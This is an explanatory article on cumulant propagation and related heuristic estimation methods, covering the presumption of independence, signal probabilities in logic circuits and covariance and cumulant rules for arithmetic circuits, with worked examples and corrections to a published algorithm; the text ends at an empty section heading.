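# Cumulant propagation and mean-field methods for heuristic estimation

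## Estimating a computation's average output by reasoning about its parts

Cumulant propagation estimates the average output of a computation without running it. The computation may be a logic circuit, a sequence of additions and multiplications, or a neural network, and its inputs are random numbers with a known distribution. The method starts with a short statistical summary of the inputs, made up of their means, the covariances between pairs of them, and higher-order generalisations of covariance called cumulants. It then works out the same summary for each intermediate value in turn until it reaches the output, assuming that any correlations the summary leaves out are zero. Mean-field theory in physics and belief propagation in computer science rest on similar simplifications. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has adopted the method in the hope of analysing trained neural networks.

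### Three ways to find an average

The task is to find the expected output of a fully specified computation, given a probability distribution over its inputs. For a logic circuit whose n input bits are independent fair coin flips, the expected output is the probability that the circuit outputs 1, which equals the fraction of the 2ⁿ possible inputs that produce a 1. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) pose the problem for neural networks in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They use a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which alternates multiplication by a matrix of weights with a fixed nonlinear function applied to each neuron. The inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the goal is to find the average value of each output neuron. Many loss functions (numerical scores of how badly a network does) can be treated the same way, because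 the loss can be added as a final step of the network.

Wu and colleagues fix the weights and average only over inputs, which physicists call a quenched average. An annealed average is taken over random weights instead, so it describes a typical network rather than the specific one being studied.

Calculating the average exactly by checking every input takes eight checks for three input bits but 2²⁵⁶ for 256 bits, and nobody knows a general shortcut. Counting the inputs that make a logical formula true is a standard example of a #P-complete problem, so an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for a huge family of other counting problems. The same difficulty arises for neural networks. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts the standard proof, which turns a formula into a network whose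 output is positive exactly on the inputs that satisfy the formula. Anyone who could measure the volume of that positive region could count the satisfying assignments. Even small networks can be hard to analyze. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves #P-completeness for networks only three neurons wide that take a single number as input, where the task is to count how many of a finite set of test points the network maps to zero. These are worst-case results, and they leave open whether a fast calculation can come close on most computations, or on the ones that people care about.

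In practice, nearly everyone uses Monte Carlo sampling, which means running the computation on N random inputs and averaging the results. This requires only the ability to run the computation. If a single run has variance σ², the mean squared error of the average is σ²/N, so the typical error shrinks only as 1/√N and each further decimal digit requires a hundred times as many runs. The weakness of sampling is clearest with rare events. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that it would take about 2²⁵⁶ samples to distinguish a circuit that outputs 1 with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶ from one that does so with probability 2⁻⁵¹².

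The remaining approach is to push a summary of the input distribution through the computation. Unlike sampling, this gives an estimate without running the model even once, as ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* points out. Christiano and colleagues illustrate the idea with a billiard table. Fifteen balls start at random places on the left half of a frictionless table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction, and the task is to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left half twenty seconds later. The exact state of the table takes 60 numbers (two of position and two of velocity for each ball), and the distribution over those numbers soon becomes too complicated to track. But if we treat the balls as independent, a single distribution over four numbers describes any one of them, and it is easy to follow through time. Within twenty seconds each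 ball is almost exactly as likely to be on the right as on the left, so the estimate is 50%. The amount of calculation does not grow with the number of balls, so the same method would work for 10²⁰ gas molecules.

The billiard table also shows what such a summary can miss. If all the balls start moving almost straight up and down the table, on well-separated lines, they never collide and never leave the left half. Christiano and colleagues calculate that this case contributes a leftward bias that shrinks with time t roughly as 1/t¹⁵, while the bias in the independent-balls estimate shrinks exponentially. After a long enough time, the neglected case therefore accounts for most of the true bias. The 50% estimate is still excellent, but using the same method to estimate the small departure from 50% would give a badly wrong answer.

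### The presumption of independence

Treating the balls as independent is an example of what Christiano and colleagues call the presumption of independence. When nothing is known about how X and Y relate, they estimate the average of the product XY by assuming E[XY] = E[X]E[Y] by default, and revise the estimate if they find a reason to. They credit the mathematician Terence Tao with stating the idea in nearly the same form in 2012.

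Their leading example, which is also Tao's, is twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13 that differ by two. A random whole number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/ln² N, and there would be about N/ln² N twin prime pairs up to N. But the two events are not independent. A prime x (other than 2) is odd, so x + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other small divisors lower that chance. Together, the known corrections raise the estimate by about 30%.

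The same argument applied to x and x + 1 also gives a count of N/ln² N, which is badly wrong because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues use the two cases to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. An estimate can miss by chance, as when a short stretch of numbers that should contain about one twin prime pair contains none. It can also be defeasible, meaning that somebody may later notice a connection that overturns it. The argument's probabilities measure only the first kind of uncertainty, so it can assign probability 1 to a false statement, as it does for x and x + 1.

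Outside number theory, Linus Pauling used this approach some ninety years ago on a counting problem from the physics of ice. The problem is to count the ways to put an arrow on every edge of a network so that each node has as many arrows coming in as going out. Pauling's estimate ignores the dependence between nodes. On a triangle there are eight ways to place the arrows and each node balances with probability 1/2, so the estimate is 8 × (1/2)³ = 1. The true number is 2, since the arrows can run clockwise or anticlockwise. Isaev, McKay and Zhang (2023), in *Cumulant expansion for counting Eulerian orientations*, note that Pauling's estimate never exceeds the true count. They also derive a series in cumulants that, for large and well-connected networks, gives the count to any fixed power of 1/n, where n is the number of nodes.

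### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians apply the presumption of independence by judgement, and Christiano and colleagues wanted an algorithm that would apply it by rule. They define a heuristic estimator as an efficient program that takes a formally specified quantity and a set of arguments, and returns a best guess at the quantity given those arguments. An argument is any extra input that points out structure to take into account. In cumulant propagation, it is a list of the correlations to track. They modelled the estimator on a proof verifier, which checks a purported proof and gives no verdict on a statement until it receives a valid one. A heuristic estimator, however, returns a number even with no arguments, and revises that number as it receives more.

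ARC gives the toy example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. Before anyone computes a root, the sensible guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the guess for the sum is 90. An argument showing that the sixth digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. A second argument, showing that the sixth digit of √102 is 4, brings it back to 90. Twenty such arguments, one for each root, would give the exact sum.

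Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a reasonable estimator should have, including linearity (the estimate for X + Y is the sum of the separate estimates), respect for proofs, and indifference to irrelevant or repeated arguments. They knew of no estimator with all six. In *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) proposed that an estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors, but they found obstacles to making this requirement precise. The term "heuristic estimator" therefore describes a goal, and cumulant propagation is an imperfect attempt to reach it.

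The list deliberately omits the property that every valid argument brings the estimate closer to the truth, because no estimator can guarantee it. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and nothing is known about any of them, so the estimate of A + B + C is 0. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, and the valid proof has made the estimate worse. Someone who picks arguments in order to mislead can therefore usually succeed.

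### Why the reason matters as well as the number

Sampling is simpler than heuristic estimation, but it can miss rare events and does not explain why a computation behaves as it does. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on each of 1,000 random inputs. Christiano and colleagues grant that this is more convincing than any heuristic argument that the circuit nearly always outputs 1, since no overlooked correlation can invalidate it. But sampling would give the same result if someone had cryptographically scrambled the circuit to hide its structure, whereas a short proof that the circuit always outputs 1 would have to undo the scrambling. They hope that a heuristic argument can expose structure as a proof does, without providing a proof's certainty.

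They describe the difference as one between induction and deduction. If 1,000 randomly chosen terms of a sum with 2²⁵⁶ terms all turn out to equal 7, an inductive reasoner assumes that the unseen terms are similar and estimates the sum at about 7 × 2²⁵⁶. A deductive estimator replaces its earlier guesses for those 1,000 terms with 7 and leaves its other guesses alone, so its estimate of the sum changes negligibly. ARC now uses the term "mechanistic estimate" for the deductive kind, which is derived from the parts of the computation and never assumes that unseen cases resemble sampled ones.

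Christiano and colleagues admit that they cannot define this distinction formally. They can't define it by the use of randomness, because sampling at inputs chosen by a fixed, random-looking formula reveals no more about the circuit's structure than random sampling does. Their general definition of a heuristic estimator doesn't draw the distinction either, since Monte Carlo sampling satisfies it. The lack of a formal definition matters little for the claim about rare events, which anyone can test by comparing errors. It matters more for the claim about explanation, which for now rests on intuition and analogy.

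### Moments, covariances and cumulants

The presumption of independence fails in the simplest calculation one could ask of it. Let z be a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let a circuit multiply z by itself. Treating the two factors as independent gives E[z]E[z] = 0, but the true average of z² is 1. The covariance of two variables is, by definition,

Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y],

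which is exactly the error that the presumption makes. The covariance of z with itself is its variance, 1, and adding that to 0 gives the right answer.

An estimator that carries covariances along with means therefore gets z² right. Products of three or more factors call for something further. A moment is the average of a product, such as E[X], E[XY] or E[XYZ], and its order is the number of factors, counting repeats. The joint cumulant κ of a group of variables is the part of their joint moment that lower-order moments do not account for. The partition formula makes this exact. Split the variables into non-empty blocks, multiply together the cumulants of the blocks, and add up the results over every possible way of splitting; the total is the moment. For the first three orders:

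- E[X] = κ(X)
- E[XY] = κ(X)κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)
- E[XYZ] = κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Y)κ(Z) + κ(X, Z)κ(Y) + κ(Y, Z)κ(X) + κ(X, Y, Z)

Each line introduces one new cumulant and so defines it. The cumulant of order 1 is the mean, and the cumulant of order 2 is the covariance. Rearranging the last line gives the cumulant of order 3:

κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[X]E[Y]E[Z] − Cov(X, Y)E[Z] − Cov(X, Z)E[Y] − Cov(Y, Z)E[X]

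The main reason to use cumulants instead of moments, which are much easier to define, is that zero is a sensible default for a cumulant but not for a moment. If X and Y are independent with means 3 and 5, for example, E[XY] is 15 but κ(X, Y) is 0. More generally, as Isaev and colleagues recall, a joint cumulant is zero whenever its variables split into two groups that are independent of each other. Setting an unknown cumulant to zero therefore extends the presumption of independence from pairs to larger groups, and at order 2 it gives the same guess as before, E[XY] = E[X]E[Y].

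A joint cumulant is guaranteed to be zero if its variables can be split into two groups that are independent of each other, but pairwise independence is not enough. For example, let X and Y be independent fair coin flips with values +1 and −1, and let Z = XY. Each variable has mean zero, and any two are independent, so the covariance of each pair is also zero. But XYZ = X²Y² always equals 1, so κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. An estimator that tracked only means and covariances would estimate the average of XYZ as 0.

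Cumulants are also linear in each argument, so κ(aX + bY, Z) = aκ(X, Z) + bκ(Y, Z), and the same holds at higher orders. We can therefore propagate cumulants exactly through additions and multiplications by fixed matrices, and need approximations only at products and nonlinear functions. Linearity also explains the name. If X and Y are independent, every mixed term in the expansion of a cumulant of X + Y is zero, so the cumulants of X and Y add up, or accumulate.

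The cumulants of a Gaussian (normal) distribution above order 2 are all zero, which makes the fourth moment of z easier to compute. There are fifteen ways to split four copies of z into blocks, but any split with a block of one, three or four copies contributes zero, because the mean and the cumulants of orders 3 and 4 are zero. That leaves the three ways of splitting them into two pairs. Each contributes 1 × 1, the product of two variances, so E[z⁴] = 3. Treating z² times z² as a product of independent factors, each averaging 1, would give 1 instead.

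Conversely, a variable whose cumulants all vanish from order 3 upwards must be Gaussian, as *Cumulants asymptotics for the zeros counting measure of real Gaussian processes* (2021) states. An estimator that keeps all the means and covariances and truncates the rest, setting every untracked cumulant to zero, therefore treats the variables as jointly Gaussian. Christiano and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the Gaussian has the greatest entropy of all distributions with given covariances, so using it adds the fewest assumptions beyond them.

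This interpretation fails at higher orders. A distribution with a non-zero cumulant of order 3 or more cannot have only zero cumulants from some later order onwards, so if an estimator tracks third or fourth cumulants and treats the rest as zero, its summary fits no actual distribution. Christiano and colleagues say they do not think zero is the right guess for a missing cumulant, but they think it is better than nothing and that an obvious improvement is hard to find.

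## Signal probabilities in logic circuits

Chip engineers have estimated averages this way since the 1970s. They call the probability that a wire carries a 1, when the circuit's inputs are random bits, the wire's signal probability. This is also the mean of the wire's value.

Circuit designers want signal probabilities partly to predict power use. In conventional chips, a wire uses energy when its value changes. *RENESIS* (Thornton 2026), which describes a design tool for low-energy circuits, gives the standard formula for average power as fV² times the sum of αC over all wires, where f is the clock frequency, V the voltage, C a wire's capacitance and α how often the wire switches. If successive inputs are independent, a wire with signal probability p changes value between one input and the next with probability 2p(1 − p). *A Survey of Power Estimation Techniques in VLSI Circuits* (Najm 1994)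 explains that designers need power estimates early because a chip that misses its power target requires an expensive redesign.

The other use is testing. Many chips test themselves by feeding random patterns through their own logic. A defect is usually modeled as a wire stuck at 0 or 1, which a pattern exposes only if it sets the wire to the opposite value and the difference reaches an output. Savir (1990), in *Improved cutting algorithm*, expresses the chance of exposing a fault along a chosen path as a signal probability, by adding to the model an AND gate that outputs 1 exactly when a pattern does so. A fault that one pattern in a million exposes takes about 3.9 million patterns to catch with 98% confidence, so engineers want to find such faults before they build the chip. They can also use estimated probabilities to choose how often each input should be 1, as Wunderlich (1985) did in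 *PROTEST*. In simulations of a 16-bit divider, this raised the share of faults caught by 12,000 patterns to 99.7%, from 77.2% when each input was equally likely to be 0 or 1.

### The gate rules and where they fail

Suppose a gate's inputs are 1 with probabilities p and q. If they are independent, the output is 1 with probability:

- NOT (one input): 1 − p
- AND: pq
- OR: p + q − pq
- XOR (exactly one input is 1): p + q − 2pq

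The NOT rule is always exact. The AND, OR and XOR rules presume that the inputs are independent, so they use pq as the probability that both inputs are 1. This product is the whole AND rule, and it appears only in the last term of the OR and XOR rules. Every error therefore starts at a gate where pq differs from the true probability.

Applying the rules takes a single pass through the circuit, with one small calculation per gate. If a signal splits and its branches later arrive at the same gate, the circuit has reconvergent fan-out. Without reconvergent fan-out, each gate's two inputs depend on separate sets of circuit inputs, so the answer is exact.

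In the circuit (a AND b) OR (a AND c), where a, b and c are independent fair bits, each AND is 1 with probability 1/4, so the OR rule gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/16 = 7/16. The correct probability is 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8, because the output is 1 exactly when a is 1 and at least one of b and c is 1. The OR rule gives too high a value because the two ANDs share the input a, so they are both 1 with probability 1/8 rather than 1/16.

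The AND rule does worse on the circuit a AND NOT a, giving a probability of 1/4 even though the circuit can never output 1. Errors can also build up from gate to gate. If a circuit ANDs together twenty copies of a, the estimate is about one in a million, but the true probability is 1/2.

The estimate depends on which circuit is used to compute a function. Rewriting the first example as a AND (b OR c) removes the branching, and the same rules then give 3/8. For the XOR of two fair bits, the rules give the correct value of 1/2 with a single XOR gate, but 39/64 with the usual construction from four NAND gates (a NAND is an AND followed by a NOT). Reconvergence does not always cause an error. The signals a and a XOR b share an input but are independent when b is fair, so the rules give the correct probability for an AND gate that joins them.

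The same thing happens in a slightly larger circuit, c17, the smallest in a standard benchmark set. It has five inputs and six NAND gates, so Thornton could check the rules against all 32 input combinations. The rules are exact at four gates. At the other two, where branches meet, the true probability is 0.5625, but the rules give 0.531 at one and 0.609 at the other. The errors have opposite signs, so no constant correction could fix both.

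### Exact methods and their cost

Parker and McCluskey (1975), in *Probabilistic Treatment of General Combinational Networks*, showed how Boolean operations correspond to algebra on probabilities, and gave two methods for finding the exact answer. The one that later work builds on carries polynomials through the gates instead of numbers. In the example, only a branches, so we write p for its probability and use 1/2 for b and c. Each AND becomes p/2, and the OR becomes

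p/2 + p/2 − p²/4 = p − p²/4.

Before substituting p = 1/2, the method replaces p² with p, a step called exponent suppression. This leaves 3p/4, or 3/8. Without this step, the result would be 7/16 again. The replacement is valid because a bit multiplied by itself is the same bit, so the average of a² is the average of a. Using p² wrongly treats two appearances of a as two separate coin flips. For a AND NOT a, the polynomial p(1 − p) = p − p² becomes p − p = 0.

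With k branching signals, the polynomial can have 2ᵏ terms. Savir works through a circuit with two such signals and gets an exact probability of 19/32, but notes that this worst case rules out the method for large circuits.

Conditioning on a gives the same answer. If a = 0 the example outputs 0, and if a = 1 it computes b OR c, which has probability 3/4. The average of the two cases is 3/8. Fixing a removes the shared randomness, so the ordinary gate rules are exact within each case. The computation is again exponential, since k branching signals make 2ᵏ cases.

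Binary decision diagrams often avoid this blow-up. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the inputs one at a time in a fixed order and merges parts that behave identically. For the example, it tests a first and outputs 0 if a = 0. Otherwise it tests b and outputs 1 if b = 1, and if b = 0 it tests c and outputs its value. The probability of reaching 1 can be calculated backwards through the diagram: it is 1/2 from the test of c, 3/4 from the test of b and 3/8 from the test of a. This takes one pass over the finished diagram, so the amount of work depends on the diagram's size. Bryant, in *Graph-Based Algorithms for Boolean Function Manipulation*, observes that many functions met in practice have diagrams of reasonable size, although the worst case is exponential. Multiplication requires exponentially large diagrams whatever order the inputs are tested in. *Symbolic Boolean Manipulation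 with Ordered Binary Decision Diagrams* reports 40,563,945 nodes for a 16-bit multiplier, growing 2.86-fold with each extra bit. At that rate a 32-bit multiplier would need about 8 × 10¹⁴ nodes.

Better bookkeeping is unlikely to remove the exponential growth in computation. Multiplying an exact signal probability by 2ⁿ gives the number of inputs that produce a 1, so the problem is #P-hard, like the counting problem described earlier. Krishnamurthy and Tollis (1989) note in *Improved techniques for estimating signal probabilities* that the theoretical limits also apply to Monte Carlo methods, and conclude that the only way to judge a practical method is to try it on circuits.

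### Keeping some of the correlations

If nobody can afford every correlation, the obvious compromise is to keep the ones that matter most. Wunderlich does this by conditioning on only a few branching signals. Let x and y be a gate's two inputs and s a signal that feeds both. Ignoring s changes the estimate of P(x AND y) by about

Cov(x, s) Cov(y, s) / Var(s),

so the program conditions on the signals for which this is largest. In the running example, with s = a, both covariances are 1/8 and the variance is 1/4. The formula gives 1/16, exactly the gap between the true 1/8 and the presumed 1/16. The choice is optimal in some special cases and a rule of thumb elsewhere.

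Thornton describes a 2026 tool that makes the same compromise. It tracks the joint distribution of the wires that later gates still use, which takes computation exponential in the number of those wires. When there are too many, it treats the wire whose last use is furthest away as independent of the rest. It adds up how much each of these approximations changes the distribution, and uses the total to bound the error in each reported probability.

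Ercolani, Favalli and colleagues (1992), in *Testability Measures in Pseudorandom Testing*, tackled the correlations that reconvergent fan-out creates. In the pairwise method associated with their work, each pair of wires has a correlation coefficient,

C(x, y) = P(x AND y) / (P(x)P(y)),

which equals 1 when x and y are independent. The AND rule becomes pqC and the OR rule becomes p + q − pqC. To find the coefficient between two AND gates, the method multiplies the coefficients between the inputs of one and the inputs of the other. In the example, b and c are independent of everything else, and the coefficient of a with itself is (1/2) / (1/4) = 2. So C = 2, and the OR rule gives 1/4 + 1/4 − 2/16 = 3/8. For a AND NOT a the coefficient is 0, and so is the estimate.

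This is covariance tracking in a different notation, since Cov(x, y) = P(x)P(y)(C − 1). The number of coefficients grows at most with the square of the number of wires, which is much better than 2ᵏ. But the method still has to approximate the joint probability of three wires, which it does by multiplying in their three pairwise coefficients. Adding a third branch to the example gives (a AND b) AND (a AND c) AND (a AND d), which has a true probability of 1/16. Plain independence gives 1/64, which is four times too low, and the pairwise method gives 8/64 = 1/8, which is twice too high. With six branches the formula returns 8, which is not a valid probability. Like any method that stops at pairs, it also misses the dependence in parity. The wires a, b and a XOR b are never all 1, but the method estimates the probability of this as 1/8.

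Krishnamurthy and Tollis's method needs even less computation. It corrects for the first-order effects of reconvergence in time proportional to the size of the circuit times the number of inputs. Choosing which dependencies to keep can also be hard. Marculescu, Marculescu and Pedram, who estimate power for strongly correlated inputs, report that the general problem of conditional independence is NP-complete. No efficient algorithm for it is known, so they too use heuristics.

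### Bounds instead of guesses

An engineer deciding how long to run a test may prefer a guaranteed range to a better guess. Savir, Ditlow and Bardell's cutting algorithm provides one. It cuts branches in the model of the circuit until no two branches of the same signal meet at a later gate, and lets each cut branch have any probability from 0 to 1. In the example, if we cut the branch of a that goes to the second AND, that gate's probability lies in [0, 1/2]. The first AND still has probability 1/4, so the OR lies in [1/4, 5/8], which contains the true value of 3/8. Savir, Ditlow and Bardell could not prove that the algorithm always works, but Markowsky (1987) did so in *Bounding Signal Probabilities in Combinational Circuits*.

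The algorithm is fairly fast. Jone and Das (1995), in *CACOP*, give its running time as quadratic in the circuit's size, compared with linear for a single pass of estimates. But its ranges can be too wide to use. On the circuit where the exact answer is 19/32, Savir gets [31/64, 1], and for an XOR built from four NANDs the algorithm returns [0, 1], which holds for any probability. In another of Savir's examples, a fault has a detection probability of 3/16 along the chosen path, but the best lower bound is 0, so an engineer relying on that bound could not justify any finite test length.

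*Restricted Range Cutting Algorithm (1983)* narrows the range by using the number of inversions along each branch to replace [0, 1], in some cases, with a range that stops at the signal's own probability. Restricting the cut branch in the running example to [0, 1/2] gives [1/4, 7/16], with the independence estimate as the upper end. Savir's improvement cuts some branches and handles the others with Parker and McCluskey's polynomials. It recovers 3/16 for the troublesome fault. The user must choose which signals to cut, and the choice can greatly change the width of the range. For the 19/32 circuit, keeping one symbol gives either [31/64, 31/32] or [19/32, 5/8], depending on which signal is cut.

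### How large the errors are on real circuits

Wunderlich compared estimates of fault detection probabilities with simulation on two larger circuits, conditioning on at most four signals at a time. For the SN74181, a standard arithmetic unit, the average error was 0.04 and the largest 0.15. For a circuit that multiplies and adds 8-bit numbers, the average was 0.11 and the largest 0.48. Some of the error came from the program's simple model of how a fault travels, rather than from the gate rules. The model ignored that a fault can reach an output by several paths at once.

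Thornton describes a tool that produces circuits in which a gate fires when all k of its control wires have the right value. If the controls were independent and fair, this would happen with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Estimates based on that assumption are off by 26 to 28% compared with simulation, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. Measuring how often each gate fires reduces the error to 1%, so the tool uses sampled probabilities when it optimises for switching.

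Since 2021, several groups have trained neural networks to predict signal probabilities directly. *DeepGate* (2021) started this line of work with a network whose only inputs are the type of each gate and the connections between gates. The best ordinary graph convolutional network in its comparison had an average error of 0.1386, too large to be much use. DeepGate did far better, and on one large circuit with many reconvergent structures, its error was 73.56% lower than the competing model's. Later gains have often been small. For example, *FuncGNN* (Zhao, 2025) reports a 2.06% improvement over the best earlier method.

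*CircuitGate* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses the correlation between a gate's inputs directly. For every gate, it lists the circuit inputs that each of the gate's inputs depends on and gives the network a measure of how much the two lists overlap. Training also penalises predictions that no correlation could produce. Whatever the dependence between its inputs, an AND gate with input probabilities p and q must have an output probability between max(0, p + q − 1) and min(p, q). In the running example, applying these limits to the two ANDs puts the final OR's probability in [1/4, 1/2], a narrower range than cutting gave. The table shows average absolute errors on three collections of circuits for CircuitGate and four of the twelve networks the paper compares it with. DeepGate4 is a 2025 successor to DeepGate, and GraphSAGE is a general-purpose network from 2017.

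| Predictor | ForgeEDA | EPFL | ITC'99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitGate | 0.0212 | 0.0460 | 0.0141 |
| DeepGate4 | 0.0246 | 0.0560 | 0.0154 |
| GraphSAGE | 0.0446 | 0.0536 | 0.0231 |
| FuncGNN | 0.0558 | 0.0770 | 0.0294 |
| DeepGate | 0.1604 | 0.0910 | 0.0831 |

CircuitGate has the lowest error on all three. GraphSAGE, which was not designed for circuits, has a lower error than FuncGNN on all three and comes second on EPFL, so it is less clear how much the earlier specialised designs had achieved. The twelve other methods are all neural networks, and the comparison leaves out the plain gate rules, which need no training. On c17 these rules have an average error of 0.013 over the six gates. That circuit is far too small for the result to be conclusive, but it is a reason to include the rules in the table.

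A trained predictor also differs from the other estimators in this section because it relies on new circuits resembling those in its training set. This makes it inductive in Christiano and colleagues' sense, and it doesn't show which shared signal changed the estimate. An average error of 0.02 is probably small enough for a power budget, but it is too large for analyzing a fault that only one input pattern in a million exposes.

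## Propagating means, covariances and cumulants through arithmetic circuits

Addition and multiplication are enough to express every logic gate when wires carry the numbers 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues describe cumulant propagation for arithmetic circuits, which use the same two operations but let the wires carry any real number. Such a circuit is an ordered list of nodes, each of which is an input, a constant, or the sum or product of two earlier nodes. The inputs z₁, z₂ and so on are independent standard normal variables, and the task is to estimate the mean of the last node.

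These circuits compute polynomials. The methods below work through the circuit one node at a time, without multiplying the polynomial out. In principle one could multiply it out and average it term by term, but a product like (z₁ + z₂)(z₃ + z₄)… with 100 factors has 2¹⁰⁰ terms.

### Mean propagation

The simplest version keeps one number for each node, an estimate of its mean:

- constant c: c
- input: 0
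- sum a + b: E[a] + E[b]
- product ab: E[a]E[b]

The sum rule adds no error of its own, even when a and b are dependent. The product rule is the presumption of independence, and its error is Cov(a, b).

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the rules with the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂). The first factor has mean 0 and the second has mean 1, so the product's estimated mean is 0. Expanding the product gives z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂ + z₂². The last term has mean 1 and the others have mean 0, so the true mean is 1. The estimate is wrong because both factors contain z₂. This shared dependence is the arithmetic version of reconvergent fan-out.

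### Covariance propagation

The next version also keeps the variance of each node and the covariance of each pair. An input starts with variance 1 and has covariance 0 with the nodes before it, and a constant has covariance 0 with everything. When the estimator reaches a new node, it computes that node's mean, its variance and its covariance with every earlier node j. For a sum a + b, these are:

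- mean: E[a] + E[b]
- covariance with j: Cov(a, j) + Cov(b, j)
- variance: Var(a) + 2Cov(a, b) + Var(b)

For a product ab, they are:

- mean: E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)
- covariance with j: Cov(a, j)E[b] + Cov(b, j)E[a]
- variance: Var(a)Var(b) + Cov(a, b)² + Var(a)E[b]² + Var(b)E[a]² + 2Cov(a, b)E[a]E[b]

Given correct inputs, the sum rules and the rule for the mean of a product are exact. Only the last two product rules use the joint-Gaussian assumption. The covariance of ab with j depends on the third-order cumulant κ(a, b, j), which pairwise covariances do not determine. Christiano and colleagues treat a, b and j as jointly Gaussian, which sets this cumulant to zero. The variance rule likewise drops two third-order cumulants, κ(a, a, b) and κ(a, b, b), and one fourth-order cumulant, κ(a, a, b, b).

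In the example, Cov(z₁ + z₂, 1 + z₂) = Cov(z₂, z₂) = 1, because the constant 1 and the independent input z₁ add nothing to the covariance. The estimated mean of the product is then 0 × 1 + 1 = 1, which is exact. The variance rule gives 2 + 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 = 5, which is also exact because both factors are linear functions of Gaussian inputs and are therefore jointly Gaussian.

In *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (2025), Gabriel Wu describes covariance propagation as alternating between two steps. The deduction step computes the exact means and covariances that result from applying the next operation to a Gaussian. The projection step introduces all the error by replacing the true result, which is usually not Gaussian, with the Gaussian that has those means and covariances. This is the closest Gaussian in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one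 distribution differs from another.

A projection can lose the dependence between a variable and its square. Suppose z is a standard Gaussian and a circuit computes z² at two separate nodes, u and v. The rules correctly give each node a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, and give u and z a covariance of 0, since E[z³] = 0. But jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent, so from then on the estimator treats u as independent of z, even though z determines u. When it reaches v = z × z, it computes Cov(v, u) as 0, but the true covariance is 2 because u and v are always equal.

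The estimate for z⁴ therefore depends on the wiring. It is 1 + 2 = 3, which is correct, if the circuit multiplies u by itself, but only 1 if the circuit multiplies u by v. A circuit that subtracts the second product from the first always outputs 0, but covariance propagation estimates its mean as 2.

### The general product rule

The missing 2 is the third-order cumulant κ(z, z, u). To include it, the estimator needs rules for cumulants of any order. Let Y stand for any group of other nodes. For a sum, linearity gives κ(a + b, Y) = κ(a, Y) + κ(b, Y). For a product, the rule is

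κ(ab, Y) = κ(a, b, Y) + Σ κ(a, S) κ(b, T),

where the sum runs over every way of splitting Y into two groups S and T, either of which may be empty.

The proof expands the same moment, the average of ab times the product of the variables in Y, in two ways. First, we apply the partition formula with ab as a single variable and group the partitions by the set B of members of Y that share a block with ab. For each B, the remaining blocks run over all partitions of the rest of Y, so their contributions sum to the moment of the rest. The whole moment is therefore the sum, over all B, of κ(ab, B) times the moment of the rest.

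Next we apply the formula with a and b as separate variables, and let B be the set of members of Y that share a block with either of them. The blocks containing a and b contribute κ(a, b, B) if a and b share a block, and κ(a, S)κ(b, T) for some split of B into S and T if they don't. The moment is again a sum over B, with the right-hand side of the product rule in place of κ(ab, B). When Y is empty, comparing the two expansions gives the rule. For larger Y, if the rule holds for every smaller set, all the terms match except the one where B = Y, and that one must match too because both expansions equal the same moment.

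The rule is a special case of a formula that Leonov and Shiryaev published in 1959, which covers cumulants of several products at once. Ahlbach, Usatine and Pippenger (2012), in *A Combinatorial Interpretation of the Joint Cumulant*, prove the general version. It lists all the individual factors and adds up products of cumulants over the partitions whose blocks link every product to the others, directly or through a chain. Burchardt (2018), in *Algebras with two multiplications and their cumulants*, writes out the case with one other variable, y:

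κ(ab, y) = κ(a, b, y) + κ(a, y)κ(b) + κ(b, y)κ(a).

The last two terms are the covariance rule given earlier, and the first is the term that the Gaussian assumption removes.

Tracking third-order cumulants gives the correct estimate for u × v, the product of the two copies of z². To find κ(u, z, z), we write u as z × z. The fourth-order term κ(z, z, z, z) is zero because z is Gaussian. The remaining terms come from the four ways to split the other two copies of z between the two factors of u. The two splits that put one copy with each factor contribute Var(z)Var(z) = 1 each, and the other two contribute zero. So κ(u, z, z) = 2, which gives Cov(v, u) = 2 and an estimate of 3 for u × v.

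### Algorithm 1 and its misprints

Christiano and colleagues turn these rules into a procedure, Algorithm 1 in their paper. It takes a circuit and a list of groups of nodes, and computes one cumulant for each group. A group can repeat a node, since the variance of a is κ(a, a). The algorithm orders the groups so that each cumulant is computed after the ones it depends on. For each group, it picks the node that comes latest in the circuit and uses the sum rule or the product rule to replace one copy of that node with its inputs. It treats any cumulant not on the list as zero. The answer is the cumulant of the last node on its own, which is its mean.

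The algorithm's printed product step contains a misprint that implementers have to correct. It sums κ(a, S)κ(a, T) instead of κ(a, S)κ(b, T), so it gives the mean of a product as Cov(a, b) + E[a]² instead of Cov(a, b) + E[a]E[b]. On the circuit (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), the misprinted formula happens to give the correct mean, 1 + 0 = 1, but with the factors reversed it gives 1 + 1 = 2.

The printed tests for constants and inputs also need a correction. They check whether the number of groups on the list is 1 or 2, but they should check the number of nodes in the current group. A constant c has cumulant c in a group by itself and 0 in any larger group. An input has cumulant 1 in a pair with a copy of itself and 0 in every other group of inputs and constants.

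### Truncation and repeated squaring

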